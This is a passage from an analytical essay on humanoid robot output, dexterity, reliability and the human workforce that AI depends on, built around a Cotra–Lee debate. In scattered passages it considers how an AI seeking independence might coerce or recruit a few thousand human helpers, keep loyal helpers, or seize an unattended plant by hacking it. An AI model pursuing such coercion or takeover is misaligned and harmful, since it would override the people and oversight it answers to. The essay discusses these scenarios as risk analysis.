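| 2025 | About 7,000 | IFR: sales for industrial and professional use | The Straits Times |
| 2025 | 13,317 | Source not named: worldwide shipments | International Business Times |
| 2025 | About 14,400 from China, implying 17,000 worldwide | A report published in March 2026: shipments | 廖 |
| January to June 2026 | More than 22,000 | DIGITIMES: shipments | Yu |
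| January to June 2026 | More than 40,000 from China, implying at least 41,000 worldwide | A Chinese industry group: shipments | 廖 |

The worldwide totals in the third and last rows are arithmetic from China's share, which the two reports put at 84.7% and 97%.

Much of the gap for 2025 probably comes from sources counting different robots. IFR counts a robot as humanoid only if it looks like a person and operates autonomously in surroundings designed for people, though the robot doesn't need legs. IFR leaves out consumer and military robots and counts medical ones separately.

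Those exclusions must lower IFR's count a great deal, because three Chinese companies alone exceeded its world total. Unitree shipped 5,511 humanoids, Agibot shipped 5,168, and UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size ones, for a total of nearly 11,800. IFR may have left out many of these as consumer products, or because a person steers them by remote control. It may also have missed some, because it relies on data from suppliers and national associations.

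Companies can also count the same robots in different ways. Unitree's listing prospectus shows that it built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. Customers had not yet accepted some of the shipped robots by the end of the year. International Business Times reports that Unitree shipped only 4,200. If its world total of 13,317 includes that figure, using the prospectus's shipment figure instead would raise the total to about 14,600.

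The gap for the first half of 2026 is harder to explain. Agibot's production grew from 5,000 to 15,000 robots in about six months, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). If that means it built 10,000 in the half-year, the other Chinese companies would have had to ship 30,000 to reach the industry group's total. Unitree built fewer than 6,000 in all of 2025, and UBTECH ended that year with the capacity to make a little over 6,000 a year. Either several companies expanded enormously within months, or the group counted machines that others would not. The group did not disclose its method, as 廖 points out. The DIGITIMES figure of 22,000 is easier to believe but could still be wrong.

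Forecasts for all of 2026 also vary. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China from 28,000 humanoid robots to 50,000, as Liao reported in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026). Bank of America expects 90,000 worldwide. Agibot alone expects to ship between 40,000 and 50,000, which would leave at most 10,000 for its Chinese competitors under Morgan Stanley's forecast. To meet that target, Agibot would have to make three or four times as many robots in the second half of the year as in the first.

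### What the humanoids do

Most of the humanoid robots sold in 2025 may not have replaced any workers. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many were not doing productive work. Research institutions bought some of them, and companies bought others to generate data for training AI models. To generate this data, a person can steer a robot through a task thousands of times while it records camera footage and the movements of its joints. A robot used this way collects data and creates a job for the person steering it.

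Some humanoid robots perform at public events. In August 2026, humanoids ran and boxed at China's robot games and danced at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. Companies at the conference also showed them picking items off a moving conveyor belt and stacking boxes.

Car companies were among the first to try humanoids in real production, but Bieller said they were using single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers per plant. Agibot plans to ship at least 40,000 robots in a year, but Zhan Kun, who runs its supply chain, said the main obstacle to selling more was finding enough uses that made commercial sense, rather than making enough robots.

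One of the longest trials took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over 11 months, humanoids from the American company Figure lifted sheet-metal parts and put them in place for welding. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of work and helped build more than 30,000 cars, according to International Business Times, which gives no source for these numbers.

That works out at about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds, a respectable pace for a repetitive job. But the entire trial supplied less labour than one full-time employee, who would have worked about 1,900 hours over the same 11 months at 40 hours a week. The robots "helped to build 30,000 cars" by loading about three parts for each car. It would also be useful to know how often a person had to step in, because a robot that needs a technician beside it saves very little labour.

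The shorter trial, at Longcheer Technology in Nanchang, China, ran from 23 to 28 June 2026. Eight Agibot robots worked around the clock on a tablet production line. They loaded and unloaded the machines, moved products between them and separated good products from faulty ones. Agibot said they positioned items to within a millimetre and sorted with a 100% success rate. If none of the robots ever stopped, they worked for 1,152 hours in total, nearly as long as Figure's robots had in 11 months.

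China Daily quotes only Agibot executives, so the manufacturer is the only source for these results. A 100% success rate also means little without the number of products sorted. If the robots sorted 1,000 tablets without a mistake, their true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, a plant making 50,000 tablets a day would missort 150 of them. The company also didn't compare the robots' speed with that of the people who normally do the job.

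The most important figure from Longcheer may be the robots' setup time, which Agibot said fell from about four months for the first workstation to one or two weeks for later copies. If other factories can repeat this, a company with hundreds of identical workstations could automate them quickly once the first one worked. Quick setup of copies would help much less in a power station, where a technician might do a different job every hour.

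The battery maker CATL says a robot that fits connectors on a production line has entirely replaced manual work at that step, with more than 99% accuracy, according to Коммерсантъ's *IFR* (2026). At exactly 99%, a line fitting 10,000 connectors a day would produce 100 bad ones, which a person or another machine would have to find. Коммерсантъ also reports Figure's claim that several of its robots sorted parcels for about 200 hours without help from an operator.

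Tesla's promises about its humanoid robot, Optimus, are a reason to be cautious about manufacturers' plans. In July 2024 its chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped to make large numbers of them for other companies in 2026. In January 2025 he said Tesla planned internally to build about 10,000 that year, though he doubted it would reach that number and expected several thousand. By April 2026 Tesla had converted part of its factory in Fremont, California, to make robots and was aiming for a million a year. International Business Times still described factory testing as early, with sales to the public planned for late 2027.

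### Turning growth rates into years

The calculations below use growth rates to work out how long it would take to reach a given number of robots if the growth continued. They are not forecasts.

If the world's stock of 5 million industrial robots grew 9% a year, it would double to 10 million in eight years, around the end of 2033. Even that would require factories to buy more robots each year than the year before. If they installed 600,000 a year indefinitely and each robot lasted 12 years, the stock would level off at 7.2 million. If the world's stock grew at the rate China's has recently, it would reach 10 million in three years.

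Suppose manufacturers make 100,000 humanoids in the first year, slightly more than Bank of America expects for 2026. The first column gives the time until yearly output reaches 100 million. That is far more than AI would need to survive without people, so the second column gives the time until manufacturers have built 10 million in total. On Binder's figures, 10 million is about enough to replace the tens of millions of workers that Cotra guesses AI needs.

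| Growth in yearly output | Until output reaches 100 million a year | Until 10 million built in total |
|---|---|---|
| 9% a year | 80 years | 27 years |
| 24% a year | 32 years | 15 years |
| Doubles every two years | 20 years | 11 years |
| Doubles every year | 10 years | 7 years |
| Triples every year | About 6 years | 5 years |

The 24% row uses the 2025 growth rate of professional service robots. Doubling every two years is the growth rate of products, such as solar panels, that Davidson and Hadshar compared with robots. Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million humanoids in 2030 would require output to nearly double every year until then.

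The second column matters more for the period of dependence, and it varies much less than the first. Going from 24% growth to yearly doubling takes 22 years off the time until output reaches 100 million, but only eight off the time until there are 10 million robots. Both columns leave out wear. If humanoids lasted only two or three years, many of the first 10 million would be scrap before manufacturers had built the last of them. The figures also assume that the robots can do the work, which today's robots mostly can't.

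Humanoid production growth so far doesn't settle which row to pick, because the available counts give very different growth rates. Doubling the DIGITIMES figure for the first half of 2026 gives 44,000 for the year, about 2.6 times the 17,000 implied for 2025. Doubling the Chinese industry group's figure and comparing it with IFR's 7,000 gives nearly twelvefold growth. The second comparison is clearly unfair because the two bodies count different things, but the first also mixes sources.

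Better counts would solve only part of the problem, because one company can transform the total in an industry this small, as Agibot may be doing. Growth from 7,000 to 70,000 takes a few new factories and willing investors, but the next tenfold increase would require a great many customers who want robots for work.

Early buyers of humanoid robots differ from later ones. A university laboratory might buy five to study, and a car company might buy twenty for a trial. Purchases by thousands of laboratories and for hundreds of trials could double sales every year for a while, even if no robot ever earned back its price. Sales would then stall unless the trials had gone well enough for companies to order robots for whole plants.

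South Korea shows that robot installations can stop growing even when the robots are useful. It has more industrial robots per worker than any other country, and its car and electronics plants have made money from them for decades. Yet the number installed has stayed at around 31,000 a year since 2019. Presumably companies there have already automated much of what a fixed arm can profitably do, and the remaining jobs need more versatile machines.

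Present sales are also weak evidence for a long period of dependence, because a humanoid that could do those remaining jobs would not face the same limit. If someone built one next year, its sales could grow much faster than those of earlier robots. Buyers would have a reason to order thousands at a time, and Agibot says most of its new suppliers in 2025 were car-industry suppliers or listed companies, which already know how to make things in large numbers.

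## What slows the replacement of human workers

Manufacturers know how to make robots in large numbers, but nobody has yet made one that can do a maintenance technician's job. The debate between Cotra and Lee was largely about how long that will take. Lee expects it to take decades because robots have poor hands, break down too often and still need people for the last few per cent of most jobs, and because some of what workers know isn't written down. Cotra agrees that these problems are real but thinks they could all be solved within ten years.

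### Hands and touch

Cotra asked whether humanoid robots are not yet useful because they have bad bodies or because they have bad brains. She leans towards brains, in which case better software could turn existing robots into useful workers. If the problem is bodies, even a brilliant AI would have to wait for better ones.

The best-known argument that robots' bodies are holding them back comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. His group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began building humanoids in 1992, and he later sold thousands of them to factories. Brooks (2025) explains in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some of them detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so you can tighten your grip before you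 drop it. Other sensors, in the muscles and tendons, measure stretch and force.

A laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman lighting a match with and without some of this sensing. She first took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she took four times as long, fumbling repeatedly and failing to pick up a match that had fallen on the table.

She did light it, though. A $30,000 robot working around the clock at a quarter of human speed, in place of $30-an-hour labour, would save its owner $1,260 a week and pay for itself in about 24 weeks. When a reader made a similar point, Brooks replied that he wasn't arguing about speed. He thinks robots trained by current methods will not learn such tasks at all.

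Brooks argues that humanoid robots are learning from the wrong data. Computers learned to recognise speech from recordings, after engineers had spent decades working out which parts of a voice a listener needs to hear. Computers learned language from writing, which people invented to carry language across time and distance. Nobody has a comparable way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back. Tesla and Figure have been training their humanoids largely on video of people doing tasks, which shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, guesses from published videos that robots taught by demonstration are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough to fold a towel.

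This is an argument against learning from ordinary video alone, and Brooks accepts that other sensors might solve the problem. He describes an MIT device that attaches a robot hand to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the resistance, while the robot's touch sensors record contact. If many people used devices like this, they could collect the missing data. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. He expects plenty of robots in 15 years, many with wheels, grippers or suction cups, though he thinks people will still call them humanoids.

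Binder thinks a machine doesn't need a good hand. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, and people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. The hooks are slightly weaker evidence, because their wearers can feel the pull of the cable through the harness, while remote manipulators combine a machine's body with a human brain. If a person can do a job by steering a robot, the robot's body must be good enough for that job, and the robot lacks only the ability to control it.

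*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test by the robot-software company Physical Intelligence. Ten experienced operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours steering various robots, tried to fold a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms. None of them had folded a shirt with those arms before. The company's model, π0.7, had no examples of those arms folding laundry either, and it got about as far as the operators did on their first attempts. The operators would presumably have improved with practice.

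Both sides seem to be right about different jobs. Control is the main limit on jobs that a skilled operator could already do through a robot. If the operator would fail because the robot's fingers lack a sense of touch, better software may not help much until someone builds a better hand or redesigns the job. Binder expects a lot of redesign. For example, if a drill is bolted to a robot's arm, the robot doesn't need to grip it and squeeze the trigger.

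### What robot models can do

Most recent progress in control comes from general-purpose robot models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid, including its legs. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects success rates from DeepMind's own charts.

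| Task | Hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Ziplock bag | Five fingers | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Five fingers | 32% |
| Precise insertion | Two-fingered gripper | 90% |
| Putting together sets of tools | Two-fingered gripper | 79% |
| Picking up and placing objects | Two-fingered gripper | 74% |

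The same model controlled a two-fingered hand and a five-fingered one, and it mostly did better with two fingers, but the tasks differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The five-fingered hand also has 22 separate movements to coordinate, so its low scores could be due to poor control as much as poor touch. The two light-bulb tasks are easier to compare. People line up the thread of a bulb largely by feel, and the robot screwed one in on barely a third of its attempts, though it could nearly always take one out.

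With a different pair of hands, the humanoid picked things up from a shelf 76% of the time, from a table 68% and from the floor 46%. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that the robots still need to move faster and that the company is still working towards human-level dexterity. A smaller version of the model can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot from a few hours of data, usually fewer than 200 examples. This could help automation spread faster, because a new machine would not need a new model.

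Most robots used to fail in unfamiliar surroundings. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It had to follow 14 sequences of three to six instructions, for tasks such as tidying objects away and cleaning up spills. They report a high success rate and a large improvement over Physical Intelligence's two previous models. *WLA³* (2026) describes a test of another model, also run by its developers, on six tasks with the objects moved and the lighting and background changed. The model succeeded 82% of the time, against 66% for π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, but both had first trained on demonstrations of those same tasks.

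Robot models usually handle changes in lighting and background better than changes in the camera's position or in the starting positions of the robot and objects, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). In a mine, camera positions and starting positions both change every day.

Robots' scores depend heavily on the test. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), π0.5 succeeded 97% of the time on one set of simulated tasks and 41% on another, which simulates household work. Results on real robots are hard to reproduce, according to *X2Real* (2026), because laboratories use different robots, rooms and rules. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) offers a low-cost standard set-up that laboratories can copy. In that set-up, ACT, an older method that imitates demonstrations, succeeded in 18% of trials on familiar tasks and 8% on altered ones.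 These figures don't show how much better WLA³ is than ACT, because the two were tested differently.

All of these success rates are too low for factory work. If a job has ten steps and a robot gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes only 35% of jobs without a mistake. Newer systems can notice some failures and try again, which helps with mistakes like dropping a towel, but trying again can't undo damage like a cracked wafer.

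### Robots that break down

Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. He says nobody could run a business on a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out.

Simpler robots last much longer. The standard statistics are based on an assumed working life of 12 years for an industrial arm. Hands are the weak point because, according to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are tough, strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Factories mostly use suction cups or pairs of parallel fingers instead. The parallel-finger design dates from the mid-1960s, and one German company sells more than 1,000 varieties of it.

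Trials of humanoid robots have been too short to show how the whole machine will age. Figure's robots worked for 1,250 hours over 11 months at BMW. A robot on a round-the-clock production line would reach that total in under eight weeks.

A robot that breaks down every week can still be worth using if it saves its owner more between breakdowns than each repair costs. Suppose each repair costs $3,000, including transport. A robot that saves $600 a week, by working one shift at half human speed, has to run for five weeks between breakdowns to cover the repairs. A robot that saves $5,040 a week, by working day and night at human speed, has to run for a little over four days. Lee's robot with the bad elbow would lose money in the first case and might make some in the second. Chip plants and power stations run day and night, so they could use less reliable robots than most employers could.

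Making repairs quick and cheap would help as much as making them less frequent. If a technician on site could replace the elbow motor in half an hour for $200, a weekly failure would be only a nuisance. Lee agrees that once manufacturers are making a good robot in volume, its price will fall fairly predictably as production doubles, but he sees no similar rule for how easy it is to repair.

An AI that had to manage without people could accept robots too unreliable for any business to buy. If every robot broke down once a week and another robot took eight hours to repair it, repairs would take up less than 5% of the robots' time. But the robots would need a steady supply of spare parts, such as elbow motors, and hands dexterous enough to install them.

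Another problem is that walking robots fall over. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking humanoid, because it keeps its balance with powerful motors and its legs can swing violently when it falls. Larger robots are much more dangerous than small ones when they fall. A robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the floor, or a person, with about 16 times the energy.

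Someone who appears to work for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, replied that factories already accept robots that are fenced off from workers, and that a version safe enough to work among people was about two years away. Until then, keeping a robot behind a fence is awkward if it needs a person's help every few minutes.

### The last few per cent

Lee expects people to keep the last 1% to 5% of many jobs because of that sort of help. For most tasks, he says, a simple machine bolted to the floor can already do 90% of the work more cheaply and durably than a humanoid, if a person puts the box of parts next to it. Automating the person's part as well would require a robot that can walk, carry and handle surprises, and would save only a small part of one wage.

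How much human labour remains depends heavily on how often a robot gets stuck. Suppose it attempts 60 tasks an hour and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure.

| Tasks done without help | Robots one person can look after | People on duty for 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | About 3 | 3.6 million |
| 99% | 50 | 200,000 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 20,000 |
| 99.99% | 5,000 | 2,000 |

An employer that had replaced 99% of its workers would gain little profit by replacing the rest, because wages would already be a small cost. An AI that wants to be free of people would have much more reason to continue, since it could more easily recruit or coerce 2,000 helpers than 200,000.

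The table also assumes that the helpers can reach the robots, but Lee stresses that mines, forests and cable routes are spread around the world. If the 10 million robots worked at 100,000 sites and each site had one person on duty, the sites would need 100,000 people, no matter how rarely anything went wrong.

Lee's main example of slow progress is Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as a Google project in 2009. He recalls that ten years ago its software handled about 99% of cases correctly, and people thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%. Cutting errors a hundredfold would take about seven years if they halved every year and 13 if they halved every two years, and nobody knew which rate to expect. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver, but Lee expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless, because the company has to build cars and win regulators' approval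 in one place after another.

People also still help the cars. In September 2025 Brooks wrote that every driverless service then operating had remote staff who watched the cars and occasionally sent them instructions, except Tesla, which put a safety operator in the passenger seat. A reader corrected him, saying that Tesla used remote operators too, and added that none of the companies was very open about how much these operators did. When a robot is confused, remote helpers can get around Lee's point about distance, but they can't free a robot that has fallen down a shaft.

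Starship makes wheeled delivery robots that travel along pavements at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, Lee saw them delivering lunches at George Mason University in Virginia and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though, as far as Lee knows, the hardware needed no breakthrough. He suspects that the company had to spend years making the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch didn't earn enough to pay for faster growth.

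Neither example fits the AI production stack very well. A taxi that makes a mistake may kill a pedestrian, whereas a robot in an empty server hall can usually stop and wait. Lunch delivery has thin margins, unlike advanced chips. Waymo also supports part of Cotra's argument, since the hardware of cars worked well for a century before anyone could write software to drive them. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. She thinks AI companies could take over more of the supply chain themselves if suppliers were slow. It is easier to imagine them taking over a chip designer than an electricity grid, which regulators watch closely.

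### Knowledge nobody has written down

Lee guesses that the chip industry might need decades to recover if all its staff vanished, because much of their knowledge is tacit and their successors would have to rediscover thousands of small facts.

Cotra gives two answers. The first is that AI will learn from the staff before they are gone. Companies would profit from automating what a Taiwanese chip engineer does, so they will train AI on his work while he is still doing it. The second is that AI may learn well enough not to need him. It would read the textbooks, do a new task badly at first and improve by trial and error.

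Robots can already learn a little from spoken advice. Ai and colleagues found that a person could talk a robot running π0.7 through a job it had never done, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. They then used the recorded instructions to train a second model to take the person's place, and the robot did nearly as well, without anyone having to steer it through the job.

Much tacit knowledge is hard to put into words, which could slow the replacement of workers who rely on it. An engineer may know that a pump sounds wrong without being able to say how. But an AI connected to the pump's sensors could learn which sounds came before a failure, and might not need the engineer's explanation. Experienced staff could also gain leverage by refusing to train their replacements, though their employer may own the records of everything they do and could use those to train an AI instead.

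Companies won't have a strong profit motive to automate every job. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the AI stack depends on many thousands of parts, and that companies have much less reason to train an AI to make an obscure valve. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of this work. She compares them with language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because they trained on a very broad range of text. Her first answer therefore works best for valuable, well-recorded jobs, and automating the rest of the stack depends on her second, general-purpose robots.

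Trial and error in a chip plant is slow. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so if a fault shows up only in the finished product, ten attempts in a row take two and a half years. Many steps can be measured much sooner. A better learner would also need fewer attempts and could run several at once, but no amount of intelligence would cut the processing time to a few hours.

In January 2026, Cotra said that AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. Her second answer requires roughly these abilities.

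### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She means that if a plague killed everyone at the start of 2036, AI systems could probably survive and keep growing for centuries. Her forecast assumes that AI's general intelligence improves greatly and that companies automate physical work at the same time as software, which she says they are trying hard to do.

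In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she said that AI will probably outperform the best human experts at any remote task in the early 2030s. It could then use human labour to build robots, and perhaps within a year or two control enough of them to make its own chips, do repairs and gather raw materials. She was very unsure how hard this last part would be.

Lee sees less than a 10% chance that AI will become self-sufficient within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never will. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots in use. His median estimate therefore implies that the prototype is roughly 30 to 40 years away.

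Little of the gap between Cotra's and Lee's medians comes from how clever they expect AI to be. Cotra noted that Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Some of the gap comes from how many robots they think an AI needs. Cotra talks about millions and Lee about hundreds of millions or more. But growing from 10 million robots to a billion takes fewer than seven doublings, which is about seven years at one doubling a year or about 13 at one every two years. The number of robots therefore accounts for at most about a third of the gap.

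Most of the remaining discussion is about how soon anyone will build a robot body good enough to copy, and whether very capable AI would speed this up. Cotra wonders whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million, and whether companies lack the knowledge or just a good enough reason to try. Lee relies more on his years of writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots, which always took longer than people expected.

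Lee's record of past delays is good evidence against Cotra's five-year possibility, which leaves almost no time for setbacks, but weaker evidence for his own median. Engineers of ordinary ability made the robots that disappointed him. If AI can match good engineers within ten years, as he allows, millions of copies of it would be working on hands, motors and batteries for the following 30. Building and testing physical parts would still take time, but a durable hand probably wouldn't take them that long.

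Lee would answer that machines may need a completely different technology to match some abilities of the body, such as healing a cut finger, which nothing made of steel and plastic can do. He compares this to flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. This is also why he thinks AI may never become self-sufficient.

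### Machines that copy themselves like bacteria

Cotra replies that AI might skip ordinary robots. She can imagine superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biological laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She suggests that AI might eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that multiply within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

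Such machines would avoid several of the obstacles that Lee describes. They would need no fingers, and they wouldn't need repairs because the colony would replace its dead members. They could also do without most of the supply chain and the workers who have specialized knowledge of it. But bacteria don't run AI systems or build power stations, and somebody would have to invent a version that did. That would take experiments with living material, which can go only as fast as the material grows.

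Lee thinks that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to do without people, but that a new kind of technology could plausibly take decades to develop. Cotra finds it hard to assign a very low probability to a fast breakthrough. They disagree about how quickly a system far more intelligent than any person could discover radically new technology, and no such system exists to test.

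## Signs that the dependence is ending

Cotra and Lee disagree by about 40 years over when AI will stop needing people, but they would watch for many of the same signs. Both want to know how quickly manufacturers are making humanoid robots and whether the robots are improving. Cotra also wants to know how many people AI needs to keep running, a figure nobody has. Most of the other signs are useful because they help to estimate that figure.

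### How many people AI needs

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra asked how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AI systems. Her figure of tens of millions was a guess, since she knew of no detailed map of who does what. She suggested checking how automated TSMC is, then the power stations, then the rest of the AI production stack. Globaïa's supply chain map plots about 400 of the sites, but someone would still have to find out how many people work at each one and what would stop if they left.

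AI's dependence on people is better measured by the smallest workforce with which it could keep running if everyone else were gone. Counting only the people it couldn't lose individually gives an answer close to zero, because colleagues could cover for almost any worker. If one power-station technician died, for example, others would take over the shifts.

The number of people needed to keep AI running depends on how much AI there is. Suppose AI companies install four times as many chips and halve the staff that each chip needs. The workforce doubles, even though AI has come closer to running without people. To compare one year with another, we have to hold the amount of AI fixed, for instance at today's level.

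It also matters whether the count includes the farmers who feed the technicians. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross put the number of people needed to maintain technological civilisation at between 100 million and one billion, according to Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* estimates about 600 million, counting a United States of 400 million people, its foreign suppliers and their suppliers. These figures include children, pensioners and the makers of many goods that AI has no use for, so they are too high for AI alone. But a count of tens of millions is probably too low if it leaves out everyone who keeps the workers fed and healthy.

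Cotra thinks it would matter a great deal if the number of people an AI depends on fell to a few thousand, because the AI might manage to coerce that many people or find that many willing defectors among eight billion. Coercing or recruiting every miner and lineman in the world would be much harder.

Lee doesn't expect the number of people an AI civilisation needs to fall that far for a long time. Cotra asked him whether a civilisation with millions of bodies might need only thousands of them to be human, and he said no, though he didn't know whether it would need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. His reason is that the last 1% of so many jobs needs people on site all over the world.

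Suppose the number is 20 million today. It would have to halve about 11 times to reach 10,000. That would take about 22 years if it halved every two years, or five and a half if it halved every six months. American farms employed about 10 million people in 1950 and about 4.5 million in 1970, while producing more food. At that rate, 11 halvings would take almost 200 years.

The fall may not be steady. If Lee is right about remote sites, the number could halve quickly seven or eight times and then stay at around 100,000, with one person at each site. Even if it fell to 10,000, it would have to halve another 13 times to reach a single person, though by then an AI might prefer to keep a few loyal helpers.

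Someone keeping this count should also record how many of the workers are specialists. If AI needs 20 million workers but can talk any healthy adult through 19 million of the jobs, only the other million are hard to replace. The number of specialists could therefore fall years before the total does.

### Sites that run with nobody inside

In industry, a "lights-out" site is one that runs without anyone there who needs light. TechTarget finds that some data-centre managers use the term to mean full automation all year round, while others use it to mean that staff go home at night or at weekends. Some sites described this way still have technicians who monitor them remotely and visit to make repairs.

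Large data centres are not yet fully automated. An expert told Monsanto (2025), in *Some cloud experts say lights out data centers are a bright idea*, that leaving one unattended around the clock could be very dangerous. Data Center Knowledge found few unattended data centres in operation but many reasons to build more, such as lower costs and the option of putting small sites in remote places with cheap renewable energy.

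In the longest well-known trial, Microsoft sank 864 servers in a sealed cylinder off Scotland's Orkney Islands in 2018 and left them there for two years. They failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land, perhaps because the cylinder held dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to knock anything loose. But nobody repaired the servers that did fail, and the trial still depended on people on shore to monitor the servers and supply them with electricity, and on a crew to haul the cylinder up at the end.

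Microsoft's trial is good evidence that computers can last for years without a visit from a technician, which would help an AI get through the first years after an attack. To survive for decades, an AI would also need machines that can repair a data centre, and the trial provides no evidence that they can.

Robots in ordinary data centres mostly look for problems and leave the repairs to people. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) lists patrols, environmental sensing and remote assistance among their jobs. The Utah company Novva uses several of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots to check equipment in a data centre of 1.5 million square feet. If a robot's thermal camera detects an overheating power unit, the robot alerts a technician. Jacobs's *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* reports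 that a Spot costs between $175,000 and $300,000 and that, according to Boston Dynamics, most buyers earn that back within 18 months. So a robot can be a good investment for a data centre even if it can't repair anything.

Other parts of the stack are more automated. Many hydroelectric dams and solar farms normally have nobody on site, because operators control them remotely and send a crew when something breaks. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless lorries and trains from a control centre in Perth, roughly 1,500 kilometres from the mines. People at the mines still set explosives, service the lorries and deal with breakdowns. In a modern chip plant, carriers on overhead rails move the wafers from machine to machine, while the staff look after the machines.

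All these sites have reduced the number of people doing routine work but kept those who do repairs. Longer gaps between repair visits, at ordinary sites as well as showcases, would be a sign that the dependence is ending. The measure would have to include visits by contractors, who aren't on the owner's payroll. Owners can also lengthen the gap by putting off maintenance, so a site should count only if its equipment is in as good a condition at the end of the gap as at the start.

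Unattended sites also create a security risk. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) lists stronger cybersecurity among the requirements for unattended production. If an AI hacked into a plant with 200 workers, one of them might cut the power. In an empty plant, no one would be there to do that, and the AI would immediately control working machinery.

### Robots that build and repair robots

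On 12 September 2026 UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou, China, where its humanoid robots help make more humanoid robots. The company plans to make over 10,000 robots a year there, with one leaving the line about every ten minutes. People still work in the factory, and UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work the robots do on their own, according to MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026).

The production figures suggest that the robots' share is small. At one every ten minutes, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift on about 210 days of the year. If the line ran day and night, it could make more than 50,000 a year. UBTECH may not expect to sell that many, but a factory that didn't need people would have less reason to run only one shift a day.

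Reports of robots building robots are also old. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to make industrial robots since the early 2000s, in a plant that it said could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Fanuc still employs thousands of people, because assembling a robot is only part of making one. Somebody has to make the motors, gears, sensors and chips, and design the next model.

A more useful figure would be the hours of human work in each finished robot, including suppliers' work. Suppose a humanoid takes 20 hours to assemble and its parts take another 180. Automating all the assembly would cut the human work by only a tenth. The total would have to drop to about an hour before robots would count as making robots in the sense that matters to an AI without people. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines component supply and factory construction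 times, and a list of which component makers still depend on manual work would be a good addition.

Robots have barely started to repair each other. UBTECH says that its Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes. It has two batteries, so one powers it while it swaps the other at a charging station. Factory workers don't have to bring it a fresh battery, but MixNews points out that people still have to service and repair the robot.

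Battery changes are the easiest case, because UBTECH designed the battery to come out. The sign to look for is a robot that opens up another robot of the same kind, finds out why its elbow has stopped and replaces the motor. It would also have to repair a hand, which has smaller parts and breaks more often. Manufacturers might make this easier by building robots from modules that plug together. It would then matter who repairs the broken modules, because a robot could swap an arm in five minutes and still send the old one to people in a Shenzhen workshop to be fixed.

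### What factories will pay for

Lee would watch the cost of humanoid robots and how easy they are to repair, as well as their number. Price is more informative when combined with working life, because together they give the cost per hour of work. A $100,000 robot that wears out after 1,250 hours, the length of the trial at BMW, costs $80 an hour before repairs and electricity. If it lasts 20,000 hours, a little over two years of continuous use, it costs $5 an hour. A manufacturer that halved the price by using motors that wear out three times as fast would raise the hourly cost.

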